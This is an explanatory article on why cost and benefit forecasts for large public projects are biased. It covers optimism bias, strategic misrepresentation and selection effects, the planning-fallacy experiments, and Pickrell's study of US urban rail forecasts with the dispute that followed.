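# Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation in the approval of big projects

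## How big projects are approved and how their estimates go wrong

Governments usually decide whether to build a railway, a dam or a power station by comparing its forecast cost with its forecast benefits. Most of these forecasts come from the project's promoter (the person or body that proposes it and wants it approved) or from consultants the promoter pays. The funder has to rely on them because few other people know the project as well.

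Forecasts for big projects tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. Forecasters did not, on average, overestimate costs or underestimate benefits in any of the eight project types studied, and the bias did not shrink over the 86 years. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who has worked at Aalborg and Oxford, has led much of the research, and much of the debate concerns his explanation. Researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from honest over-optimism, how much from deliberate misstatement, and how much from the way funders choose among projects.

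Some people now urge governments to direct or fund the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. They want to follow the example of the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon landings. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) describes how those two programmes led the growth of the largest projects from millions of dollars to billions. Anyone asked to fund such an AGI project needs to know how far to trust its promoters' estimates.

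### Who takes part, who pays and when the error shows

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) illustrates the roles with a road tunnel under a large city. The local government proposes the tunnel and applies to the state government for money, in competition with other projects. It hires analysts and planners to forecast the cost and the traffic. Once it has the money, it invites contractors to bid for the construction. Economists call each of these links a principal-agent relationship, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who usually knows more and may want something different.

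Taxpayers want a useful tunnel at a low price. The politicians who spend their money also want to be re-elected, and perhaps remembered. The local government knows the most about the tunnel but has good reason to play down its costs and risks, since a rival project may otherwise get the grant. Contractors bid low if they expect to renegotiate once work has begun. Consultants want to be hired again. One British project manager, quoted in Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005), thought that decent consultants reject plainly bad projects but that "there is a grey zone" in which they have an incentive to keep a project going. National transport and finance ministries may prefer realistic numbers, but Flyvbjerg judged in 2005 that they had so far had little success getting them.

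A legislature may also have to pass a law or approve funding, often with limited means of checking the figures. The New South Wales parliament's 1960 act approving the Sydney Opera House required an amendment for every 10 percent rise in the budget. Construction had started in 1959, before the drawings or the funds were complete. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the state's premier, Joe Cahill, had told his people to get far enough that no successor could stop the building. In Sweden, legislators did not have running totals of project costs. *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021), a report by the Swedish national audit office, found that neither the government nor the Transport Administration disclosed the cost increases that arose during projects.

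The people who make an estimate seldom pay when it proves wrong. Taxpayers cover most overruns on public projects, and private investors lose their money on private ones. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) points out that where a country's infrastructure budget is fixed, an overrun on one railway means that the government builds less of something else. Local promoters can gain a good deal from a project while paying little of its cost. Britain's Department for Transport once proposed that they contribute at least 10 percent, or 25 percent for light rail, to give them a stake in keeping to the budget.

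The error also comes to light late. A large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, while a typical electoral term is four years. By then the minister has often left office, and so many people have worked on the project that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Cost errors show up before benefit errors, since nobody can count passengers until the trains run. Among 37 Dutch projects that Cantarelli and colleagues followed through both phases, cost estimates rose by an average of 19.7 percent between the formal decision and the start of construction, then fell by 4.5 percent during construction. Most of the increase therefore appeared while it was still physically possible to cancel, but funders often go ahead anyway. *The Weak Spot of Infrastructure BCA* (2022), a study of seven Swedish roads and railways with massive overruns,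 attributes this partly to the rest of society treating a national investment programme as a set of promises, whatever happens to the costs.

### Measuring the error

Researchers use three measures.

Cost overrun (%) = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost × 100

Benefit shortfall (%) = (forecast benefits − actual benefits) ÷ forecast benefits × 100

Benefit-cost ratio = forecast benefits ÷ forecast costs

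A benefit-cost ratio above 1 means the project is worth more than it costs, if the forecasts are right. Costs have to be in constant prices, with inflation taken out, because at 3 percent inflation a bill grows by about a third in ten years even without a real overrun. Cantarelli and colleagues give the mixing of nominal and real prices as the main reason average overruns differ between studies.

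The data are cruder than the formulas they are used in. Data covering a project's whole life almost never exist, so researchers count only construction costs and use the first year of operation to estimate benefits. A rail line that gains passengers slowly will therefore look worse than it eventually turns out to be. Data on benefits are also scarcer than data on costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester had both for only 327 of their 2,062 projects.

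Suppose a promoter estimates that a railway will cost 100 and yield benefits of 150. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.5, and the funder approves the project. The railway then costs 45 percent more than estimated and yields 50 percent less benefit, which is close to the averages that Flyvbjerg gave for rail in 2005. It has cost 145 and yields 75, so the true ratio is about 0.52. The public loses 70 instead of gaining 50.

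The two errors multiply each other. With the overrun alone the ratio would have been 150 ÷ 145, or 1.03, and the railway would just have paid its way. The general rule is:

Actual ratio = forecast ratio × (1 − benefit shortfall) ÷ (1 + cost overrun)

with both errors as fractions. In the example the forecast ratio was 2.9 times the true one, an overstatement of 190 percent. That is near the top of the range that Flyvbjerg and Bester found, in which the typical overstatement ran from about 50 to 200 percent depending on the type of project. A railway with errors of this size would have needed a forecast ratio of at least 2.9 to break even.

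The size of a measured overrun depends on which estimate is used. Planners revise their estimates many times, usually upwards, so using a later one gives a smaller overrun. The convention is to use the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and Bester trace this convention to Don Pickrell of the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center in the United States, who argued that forecasts issued after an irrevocable commitment are irrelevant because they had no influence on the decision.

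Project managers sometimes dispute the baseline from which overruns are measured. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) records an objection from the management of two large Scandinavian crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links. The managers wanted to start from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had changed the designs and the project companies had taken over. They also did not think that politically approved additions, such as environmental protection, should count as overrun. Their overruns would have been much lower on that basis. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues kept the decision to build as the baseline because they wanted to know whether the people who made that decision were well informed. A later baseline is reasonable for the separate question of how well managers kept to the budget they were given.

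The size of a cost overrun can depend greatly on which budget is used as the baseline. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400 percent more than its published budget. The architect's son, Kim Utzon, maintains that this budget was set for political reasons at about an eighth of the real one, and that the real overrun was therefore only 100 percent.

The decision to build can be hard to date. Cantarelli and colleagues distinguish the formal decision from the real one, which politicians often make earlier and informally. In 24 of their 78 Dutch projects, construction began in the same year as the formal decision or earlier. Overruns measured from the formal decision averaged 16.5 percent, but by then estimates had already risen by an average of 63.4 percent from the first figure. If a project first estimated at 100 followed both averages, its estimate would be 163 at the formal decision and its final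 cost 190, and one could fairly report its overrun as either 16.5 or 90 percent.

Sweden shows the same pattern more recently. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked 292 projects through the national investment plans of 2010 to 2022. Their costs rose by only about 7 percent on average after the final go-ahead. Most of the growth came earlier, and projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next became 28 percent more expensive on average. In principle the government can drop a project at each of three checkpoints, but it rarely drops one that has entered the plan, so Eliasson regards that first entry as the point where the decision is effectively made. Most projects changed little in cost during planning, and a minority with huge increases accounted for most of the growth.

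### Four explanations

Four competing explanations make different predictions about the direction of the errors, their spread across projects and their persistence over time.

Technical error, the most familiar explanation for wrong estimates, includes poor data, imperfect methods, unexpected ground conditions and honest mistakes by forecasters. Flyvbjerg argues that if this were the whole explanation, overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel out, and errors would shrink over the decades as data and methods improved. One would also expect errors to vary most in the earliest, least detailed estimates. Some researchers emphasise changes to the project after approval. Nijkamp and Ubbels, whose work the review *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) summarises, blamed shifts in public opinion, pressure from interest groups, new technology, the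 state of the economy and the method of tendering, and gave strategic behaviour little importance. This explanation can account for errors that are mostly in one direction, if changes add to projects more often than they reduce them.

Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect better outcomes than experience warrants. A planner who builds an estimate from the details of the plan pictures the steps going well and leaves out much of what could go wrong, so costs come out too low and benefits too high, whether or not anybody gains from the mistake. Small entrepreneurs who own most of their company, for example, have little to gain from deceiving themselves. Yet a third of entrepreneurs regard their success as certain, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, although more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. The errors should be small where feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather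 forecasters, and large for projects that are rare or the first of their kind. Whether optimism can last for decades in a profession is disputed. Flyvbjerg thought in 2005 that experts would have learned from their mistakes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had already challenged that assumption in an exchange that Flyvbjerg (2021) describes in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*.

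Strategic misrepresentation produces errors in the same direction as optimism bias, but deliberately. Somebody understates the costs or risks, or overstates the benefits, to win approval. The errors should therefore be larger where the incentive to misrepresent is stronger. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants from a limited national budget, while road money typically arrives as a block grant, so this explanation predicts worse forecasts for rail. Flyvbjerg has since proposed that optimism explains most of the error when political and organisational pressure is low, and that misrepresentation explains more as the pressure rises, though optimism never disappears. If misrepresentation is the cause, better methods and more experience would not help much, because bad forecasts will last as long as people benefit from them. Computer game companies release titles often enough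 to know how long the work takes, but they still announce release dates they then miss, to hold back sales of competing games.

Selecting projects by their estimated cost can produce overruns even without optimism or deceit. Suppose that the estimates for all candidate projects are right on average, some too high and some too low. A funder who picks the projects that look cheapest will pick many whose costs are underestimated, and those will overrun. This selection effect is also known as the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has probably overvalued the prize. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that it arises whenever uncertain estimates influence the choice, even if other considerations matter too. It grows as the estimates become less precise and as the funder turns down a larger share of the candidates. It is weaker when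 the best projects are far better than the rest, because the funder will then pick them despite errors in the estimates. Experience with finished projects does not reveal the cause, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have cost.

Researchers cannot tell from an average overrun, however large, whether it came from optimism, misrepresentation or selection, because all three produce overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a record of overruns is not evidence of lying, but they accept that promoters may still lie. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know how errors vary with the competition for money and with the forecasters' experience, and what forecasters admit about how they reached their numbers.

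## The planning fallacy in a curriculum team and in student theses

Optimism bias is easiest to study where nobody gains from a false estimate. One such case is a curriculum project in Israel in the 1970s. Daniel Kahneman had convinced education ministry officials that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to design the course and write a textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a curriculum specialist who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters.

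In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking each member of the curriculum team to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox knew of quite a few, and realised as he answered that about 40 percent had never finished. Among those that had, he could not think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten from a similar stage. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average.

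The team discussed this for a few minutes and then carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later. By then, Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm. According to this account, nobody ever used the book. In a version that Kahneman published with Dan Lovallo in 2003, schools rarely used it.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's way of forecasting the inside view. The members knew how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated, perhaps adding a few months for safety. But the first chapters were easier than the rest, and the team was most enthusiastic when it wrote them. The members also could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later held up the work. Each such event is too unlikely to plan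 for, but so many are possible during a long project that some will probably happen.

A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from the record of similar projects and adjusts for what is special about this one. For the curriculum team, the record suggested a 40 percent chance of failure and, if the team succeeded, seven to ten years to finish. The adjusted forecast was slightly worse because the team was below average. Fox already knew this record, yet his own written guess was as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman regards the closeness of the outside view's forecast as a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. The story also covers only one team, and Fox's figures came from an informal survey from memory.

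Kahneman and Tversky gave the planning fallacy its name in a paper of 1979, with scientists and writers as their examples of people who keep underestimating despite long experience of missed schedules. They argued that people neglect information about how similar cases turned out when they have vivid details of the case in front of them. MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, summarises the correction they proposed, which has five steps:

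1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Consider what distinguishes the present case, and make an intuitive estimate.
4. Judge how well such information predicts outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further the less predictable the outcome is.

Suppose the curriculum team had used 8.5 years, the middle of Fox's range, as the average for similar teams, and had given its own guess of two years a weight of one fifth. Its corrected forecast would have been 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 7.2 years, provided it finished at all. Governments have since adopted this kind of correction as a procedure for public projects, called reference class forecasting.

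### Students predicting their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the argument by telephoning 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students were in the last semester of an honours thesis, and each was asked when they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 64 percent longer. Fewer than 30 percent finished by the date they had given. The averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.

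The researchers also asked students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, a week short of the actual figure, and fewer than half of the students finished by even the date they had given. Still, students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A funder who compared several promoters' estimates might likewise learn which project would take longest but misjudge how long each would take.

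The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than making them just to give a good impression. In a second study, on coursework and chores such as fixing a bicycle, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that they would check the predictions against the results. Those participants were just as optimistic as the others. On average, participants were 74 percent certain of finishing their academic tasks on time, and 37 percent did.

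A third group of students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish. About 71 percent of their recorded thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 1 percent were about past problems. When the researchers asked, most could remember missing an earlier prediction. They tended to attribute the delay to temporary circumstances, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness.

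In the fourth study, 123 students had a week or two to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group predicted when they would finish without any preparation. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, which was typically about a day before. A third group did the same, but also worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

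| Preparation before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering the past made no significant difference unless the students had to apply it to the current task. Even then, their predictions were off by as many days as before, but they were too long about as often as too short. This would still be a great improvement for a government with many projects, because errors in both directions roughly cancel across a budget. It would help much less in choosing between two particular projects.

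Other students predicted when members of the unprepared group would finish. On average, these observers predicted 8.5 days, while the students themselves had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Observers mentioned possible obstacles far more often than the students did, and those who had seen the students' past record usually referred to it. Outsiders may therefore be less prone to the error, although later experiments on predicting for other people have given mixed results.

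### How well the finding has held up

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) uses a 2005 literature survey to compare eight studies of tasks lasting between about two and 56 days. In all eight, people underestimated how long the tasks would take. Their predictions were on average 26 percent below the actual time, so the tasks took about a third longer than expected. Researchers have found this bias in both Japan and Canada. Most attempts to remove it failed, including asking people to list possible surprises, break the task into parts, or imagine several ways it might go.

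Very short tasks are an exception. People who had to buy a stamp, find a library book, walk to another building, fill in a form and sort a pack of cards overestimated the time for four of the five. Brunnermeier and colleagues think this is because such tasks are not unpleasant, so people gain nothing by imagining that they will end quickly. In their model, people enjoy expecting an easy job, and the bad planning that results from a little optimism does them little harm. In the simplest version, a task has two parts of equal average size. A person who weighs the pleasure of anticipation against the strain of a last-minute rush does best to believe that the second part will be a third of its true size. This person does only two thirds as much early work as a realist and is left with twice as much work as planned.

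*Motivated Procrastination* (2024) supports this account with a four-week experiment in which workers did a tedious task of unknown length. Workers with more room to deceive themselves became more optimistic about the remaining work and put more of it off. The bias came from their memory, which was selective in a way that suited them.

### Whether wanting an early finish makes people more optimistic

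Money, like comfort, might make honest people optimistic. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald tested this in 1997, and Brunnermeier and colleagues report the results. The first study was a telephone survey of taxpayers. People who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file early, finished their returns 12 days later than they had predicted, while people who expected to owe money finished only 4 days later than predicted. The two groups filed at almost the same time. But people who expect refunds may differ from other taxpayers in other ways, so the researchers then ran an experiment that assigned an incentive at random.

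Students in that experiment solved anagrams after two practice rounds. Those offered no reward predicted 6.3 minutes and took 6.4. Those offered money for finishing quickly predicted about 4.1 minutes and took about 5.4, so the reward made them faster, but by less than they expected. Students who could earn money for both speed and an accurate prediction predicted about 5.8 minutes and took about 5.5, so they showed no optimistic bias.

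The reward for speed depended on when students finished, so they gained nothing by giving a falsely low prediction, and their extra optimism was probably sincere. Larger errors under stronger incentives alone are therefore not evidence of lying, since a promoter who badly wants a railway may sincerely believe a low estimate for it.

The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the planning fallacy itself. MacDonald ran two anagram experiments for a master's thesis under Buehler's supervision, and only some of the results matched the predictions. In the first, a reward for accuracy increased the bias, largely because participants took longer over the puzzle. The second did not replicate that increase, but a reward for speed led to both shorter predictions and faster work. What participants wrote about their reasoning is perhaps more telling. Those with a reason to be accurate more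 often averaged their earlier times, while those with a reason to be quick more often dismissed them and expected to improve.

### From deadlines to budgets

The students predicted only how long their work would take. In *Delusions of Success* (2003), an article for business executives, Lovallo and Kahneman widened the planning fallacy to cover costs, risks and benefits. By this definition, a manager who underestimates the cost of a new factory and overestimates its sales makes the same mistake as the students. The extension is plausible, since delays usually cost money and the same unforeseen events cause both delays and extra costs. But the thesis experiments do not test it, because the students did not forecast costs, or benefits that depend on other people's choices, such as the number of passengers on a railway.

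Lovallo and Kahneman also argued that organisations make individual optimism worse. Departments competing for a limited budget, like rival promoters, have a reason to exaggerate the merits of their proposals, and the most overoptimistic proposals are then the most likely to win. Colleagues may treat a pessimist as disloyal. Once doubters stop speaking up, the optimists hear mostly agreement and grow more confident.

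Buehler and two colleagues found some support for this in 2005. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants who estimated times together focused more on their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability. They may also have wanted to seem positive in front of the others. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts without group discussion. That would not have helped the curriculum team, whose members wrote their guesses down privately and were all much too low.

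### Whether professionals learn from experience

Students writing a first thesis have had little chance to learn from past mistakes, whereas the people who forecast the cost of railways do it for a living. Flyvbjerg therefore doubted that honest optimism could last for decades among these forecasters. Kahneman and Lovallo, however, did not assume that experts learn from their mistakes.

One reason they may not is slow feedback. In a conversation published by the decision-making website Farnam Street (2016), Kahneman said that people need immediate feedback for the tacit learning behind expertise. He had reached this view with Gary Klein, a psychologist who generally trusts expert intuition much more than he does. Large infrastructure projects take 10 to 15 years each, so a planner who worked on one after another would see three or four open in a forty-year career, and one who changed jobs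 might never learn how an early forecast turned out.

Projects also look unique to the people planning them. A planner can blame the last overrun on a bankrupt contractor or bad soil, and expect neither problem on the next site. The students explained away their late assignments in much the same way. Fox did not think of the other curriculum teams until Kahneman asked him about them.

There is some direct evidence about experienced people. In a 1970 study that MacDonald describes, engineers forecast how long overhauls of power station equipment would take, and even the longest times in the ranges they were 95 percent sure of were too optimistic. In a 1999 experiment cited by Brunnermeier and colleagues, people underestimated how long novices would need for a task, and those with the most experience of it underestimated the most. However, *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project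 Management Institute, a professional association, examines two sets of real projects and finds little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration in one of them. If every planner shared the bias and could not unlearn it, it should have appeared in both sets.

These replies work better for individual planners than for the bodies that employ or fund them. A transport ministry outlasts its staff and can keep records of every railway it has funded. It also sees the promoter's plan from the outside, much like the observers in the tutorial experiment, who erred towards pessimism. Kahneman got Fox's figures by asking a few simple questions, and a ministry could ask every promoter the same ones. Optimism can explain why a promoter does not volunteer the answers, but it explains less well why a funder would go decades without asking.

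## Urban rail in the United States: ridership overestimated, costs underestimated

The federal government asked American cities for forecasts before paying for their railways, and the prospect of a grant gave city officials good reason to make those forecasts flattering. Congress first authorised grants for building urban public transport in 1964, covering up to two thirds of the cost. At first, most of the money helped cities take over failing private transit companies. As more cities applied, the Urban Mass Transportation Administration (UMTA), which awarded the grants, introduced a formal review in 1976 that required each city to compare several options and forecast their costs and ridership (Voulgaris, 2017, *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*).

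Local officials chose among a city's options, and the Urban Mass Transportation Administration (UMTA) then decided whether their choice was eligible for federal money. To qualify, the chosen project had to look more cost-effective at attracting passengers than the options they had rejected. The federal share could cover up to 75 percent of the construction cost, state governments often paid much of the rest, and nobody had to repay a grant if the passengers did not come.

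Suppose a city can build a railway for $400 million or a busway for $100 million. Its planners privately expect the railway to carry 20,000 passengers a day and the busway 8,000. The railway would cost $20,000 per daily passenger and the busway $12,500, so the railway would not qualify for federal funding. If the planners forecast 40,000 rail passengers, the railway appears to cost $10,000 per daily passenger and qualifies. The federal government pays $300 million and the city $100 million. If the railway is worth $200 million to residents, they gain $100 million, although the country has spent twice what the line is worth. If the cost rises to $600 million and the federal government still pays three quarters, the city pays $150 million and residents still gain $50 million.

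*A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell, 1992) compares the costs of two options for Buffalo, New York: a light rail line (a modern form of tram) in a tunnel, which the city built, and a busway. Counting construction and operation, planners expected the city's transit system to cost $87 million a year with the railway and $51 million with the busway. After federal subsidies, the local share would be $45 million and $40 million respectively. The railway would therefore cost $36 million a year more, but the local agency would pay only $5 million of the difference.

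### Forecasts and results in ten projects

In 1989 UMTA published Don Pickrell's comparison of forecasts with results for ten projects it had helped fund. Pickrell later reprinted the main figures in *Are They Fulfilling Their Promise?*. The figures use the forecasts that local officials had when they chose a project, and all costs are in 1988 dollars. Three of the systems were unfinished, so Pickrell compared them with the forecasts for the stage they had reached. The local agencies had a chance to check and correct their data.

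| Project | Forecast weekday rail passengers | Actual | Ridership shortfall | Cost overrun | Operating cost above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 569,600 | 411,600 | 28% | 83% | 202% |
| Atlanta | no forecast | 184,500 | – | 58% | 205% |
| Baltimore | 103,000 | 42,600 | 59% | 60% | no forecast |
| Miami | 239,900 | 35,400 | 85% | 33% | 42% |
| Buffalo | 92,000 | 29,200 | 68% | 51% | 12% |
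| Pittsburgh | 90,500 | 30,600 | 66% | −11% | no forecast |
| Portland | 42,500 | 19,700 | 54% | 55% | 45% |
| Sacramento | 50,000 | 14,400 | 71% | 13% | −10% |
| Miami downtown shuttle | 41,000 | 10,800 | 74% | 106% | 84% |
| Detroit downtown shuttle | 67,700 | 11,300 | 83% | 50% | 47% |

Only Washington's system carried more than half of its forecast passengers, helped by a nine-year delay during which the number of downtown jobs grew by nearly 25 percent. Total transit operating costs rose in every city after the trains started, by almost 40 percent on average, although planners had often justified rail by saying that trains would be cheaper to run than buses.

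Miami had the largest ridership shortfall. Its planners expected buses and trains together to carry 650,900 trips on an average weekday, but they carried 169,700. The railway cost $1.34 billion to build instead of the forecast $1.01 billion, and $37.5 million a year to run instead of $26.5 million.

Buffalo's planners compared 26 bus and rail options, with forecast costs ranging from $1.12 to $4.50 per passenger. They chose one forecast at $2.15, but its actual cost was $10.17. From 1984, UMTA judged projects by their cost per new rider, which excluded people who had switched from a bus. Pickrell found that most passengers on new rail lines were former bus riders, so Buffalo's cost per new rider was probably even higher.

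Buffalo is also a test of the selection effect. If each of the 26 forecasts had contained its own independent error of around $8, their range would have been far wider than $3.38. Most of the error must have been common to all the options, or at least to the rail ones, so choosing among them cannot have caused it. Selection could still have had an effect nationally, if UMTA tended to fund the cities whose planners were the most mistaken.

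In Portland, Oregon, the forecasts became less favorable long before the line opened. A draft environmental study in 1978 compared eleven options, and within months all four local governments voted unanimously for the most ambitious light rail project. In 1980 the final version raised the construction cost by 22 percent, nearly doubled the operating cost and cut expected ridership by almost a third. According to Pickrell, none of the four governments publicly discussed whether to reconsider.

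Near the opening date, Portland's planners lowered the forecast again, predicting 17,000 daily riders for the first year. About 20,000 came, and the local media reported a success, although the original forecast for 1990 had been 42,400. Lave (1991) quotes this account, by Robert Dunphy of the Urban Land Institute, a research organisation, in *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*. Something similar may have happened in Los Angeles. *Ridership on Blue Line*, a letter by Gordon to the Los Angeles Times, complained that planners had promised 35,000 daily boardings in the first year of a new light rail line and cut the forecast to 5,000 just before it opened.

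### The reply from Los Angeles

Transit agencies disputed the 1989 figures at once, and their trade association called the study a remnant of the Reagan administration's failed efforts to end federal support for transit. The most detailed reply came from Jesse Simon, a senior planner at the Southern California Rapid Transit District, the Los Angeles transit agency. He wrote it in 1990 and published a version the next year. *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* (Simon, 1991) objected mainly to the forecasts and years Pickrell had chosen and to the way he had counted costs and passengers.

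Simon wanted to use the later forecasts from each city's final funding agreement. Portland finished its line $7.5 million under the budget in that agreement, and Simon argued that most projects had done at least as well as their later forecasts. Pickrell replied that the later forecasts were less accurate than the earlier ones as often as they were more accurate. Either way, only the earlier forecasts could have influenced the officials' choice.

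Those forecasts may not have influenced the choice at all. Simon quotes a speaker at an industry meeting who doubted that Portland's officials would have voted differently had they expected a cost of $210 million instead of $172 million. The officials had a practical reason to reject the busway, which would have sent more than 500 buses an hour into a downtown transit mall with room for 260, so rail may have been a sensible choice even at the higher cost. But the city still needed forecasts that made rail look cost-effective to get the grant.

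The objection that Pickrell compared ridership with forecasts for later years is partly right. He compared Portland's ridership in its second year of operation with a forecast for its seventh, and 1989 ridership in Buffalo and Sacramento with forecasts for 1995 and 2000. Simon pointed out that Buffalo's ridership was growing by more than 10 percent a year and would double by 1995 at that rate. That would have given Buffalo about 58,000 weekday passengers, still 37 percent below the forecast of 92,000. For Washington, Baltimore, Miami and Pittsburgh, Pickrell compared ridership and forecasts for the same number of years after opening, and ridership was between 28 and 85 percent below forecast.

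Simon also objected that Pickrell's actual costs included items, such as donated land, that the official forecasts had left out. Any such mismatch would exaggerate the overruns, but probably not by much, because land and its preparation made up at most 12 percent of any project's overrun in the breakdown Pickrell published in 1992. Design changes matter more in Portland, where the line grew by 0.7 miles and three stations after the forecast. Pickrell named Portland as an exception to his finding that planners had badly misjudged the amount or price of what they needed to build.

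Pickrell adjusted the overruns in the table for inflation, so it does not explain them. Without that adjustment, the overruns on seven of the lines ranged from 17 percent in Sacramento to more than 150 percent in Washington. For four of the eight lines in the 1992 article, inflation accounted for more than half of the unadjusted increase, mostly because construction took longer than planned while prices kept rising.

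The remaining dispute was about how to count passengers. Replacing a direct bus with a feeder bus and a train turns one journey into two boardings. Pickrell therefore estimated complete trips, which cut the estimated growth in Atlanta's ridership from 103 percent to 18 percent. Counting trips is better in principle, since passengers gain nothing from changing vehicles. But operators did not record transfers reliably, and Simon noted that the total distance travelled by Atlanta's passengers had risen by 57 percent, which suggests that Pickrell may have overcorrected. The dispute affects estimates of total transit use but not the count of people on the trains, where the largest shortfalls were.

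### Where the errors came from

A ridership forecast depends on assumptions about population, downtown jobs, train service, fares, connecting buses and the cost of driving. If those turn out wrong for reasons nobody could foresee, even a good model will give a bad forecast. Pickrell compared the assumed values with the real ones and found that most were close. He then multiplied each percentage error by an elasticity, the percentage change in ridership caused by a 1 percent change in the input. An elasticity of −0.3 for fares means that a 10 percent fare increase reduces ridership by 3 percent. Pickrell used the largest plausible elasticities from earlier research, so that wrong inputs would explain as much of the forecasting error as possible.

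Miami, for example, ran about 60 percent fewer feeder buses than planned. With Pickrell's elasticity of 0.4 for feeder services, that would reduce ridership by about 24 percent. But the city also had 11 percent more downtown jobs than forecast, a slightly larger population and lower fares, which should have offset most of that loss. Ridership was 85 percent below the forecast, so nearly all of the gap remains unexplained.

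Wrong inputs explained less than half of the gap between forecast and actual ridership in seven of the eight cities, but could explain all of it in Buffalo. Planners there had expected 71,000 downtown jobs, and there were 50,900. These calculations are rough because elasticities describe small changes and some of the inputs were off by half or more, but they are probably good enough for Miami, where the gap is so large.

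Charles Lave, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, thought Pickrell's test was too generous because forecasters choose their own inputs. A planner who wants a higher ridership forecast can assume rapid growth in downtown jobs or slow growth in car ownership. The test cannot show whether Buffalo's job forecast was an honest misjudgement of the local economy or a convenient assumption.

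Lave also described what one forecaster called "compound optimism", in which a planner takes the favourable end of the range for several assumptions at once. If four such choices each raise the forecast by 20 percent, together they double it, even though each may be defensible on its own. Some of the errors Pickrell found inside the models would fit this description. Planners had underestimated how much passengers dislike changing from a bus to a train, and overestimated how easily people could walk to the stations.

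Pickrell found that errors in ridership forecasts were growing, although honest mistakes of this kind should become rarer as models improve. The average error was 44 percent for projects that cities planned in the early 1970s, 70 percent for the late 1970s and nearly 80 percent for the early 1980s. However, each average covers only a few lines, and Washington's unusually small error lowers the earliest one.

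Martin Wachs, a planning professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked forecasters directly, and Lave quotes his findings. Consultants admitted that to succeed in business they had to adjust results to suit the client, and one defended himself by saying that he was at least less dishonest than some of his rivals. Wachs also knew of at least five people who had been fired and blacklisted because they objected to instructions to revise a forecast or told newspapers that one had been distorted for political reasons. This is direct evidence that some forecasters faced strong pressure to misrepresent, but five known cases, the only count Lave gives, cannot show how common the practice was.

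Some people inflated forecasts for reasons other than money. Lave imagines an idealistic city planner who believes in public transport and finds a ridership forecast disappointingly low. The planner decides that the income assumption must have been too high, lowers it by 20 percent and is satisfied with the new result. A forecaster who rechecks only the disappointing numbers can end up with a badly inflated forecast while believing every figure in it. It would be hard, perhaps even for the planner, to say whether this is optimism bias or strategic misrepresentation.

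The pattern of cost overruns suggests that incentives mattered. Federal taxpayers covered two thirds or more of the overrun on six of the eight lines in Pickrell's 1992 article. But the federal government had already become less willing to absorb overruns on the Miami line, and in Sacramento it tried for the first time to fix its contribution in dollars. Costs overran by 33 percent in Miami and 13 percent in Sacramento, compared with 51 to 83 percent in Washington, Atlanta, Baltimore, Buffalo and Portland. Sacramento had no comparable reason to be careful about ridership, and its ridership forecast was among the worst. Two lines are limited evidence, though, and Pittsburgh kept within its budget without a fixed federal contribution.

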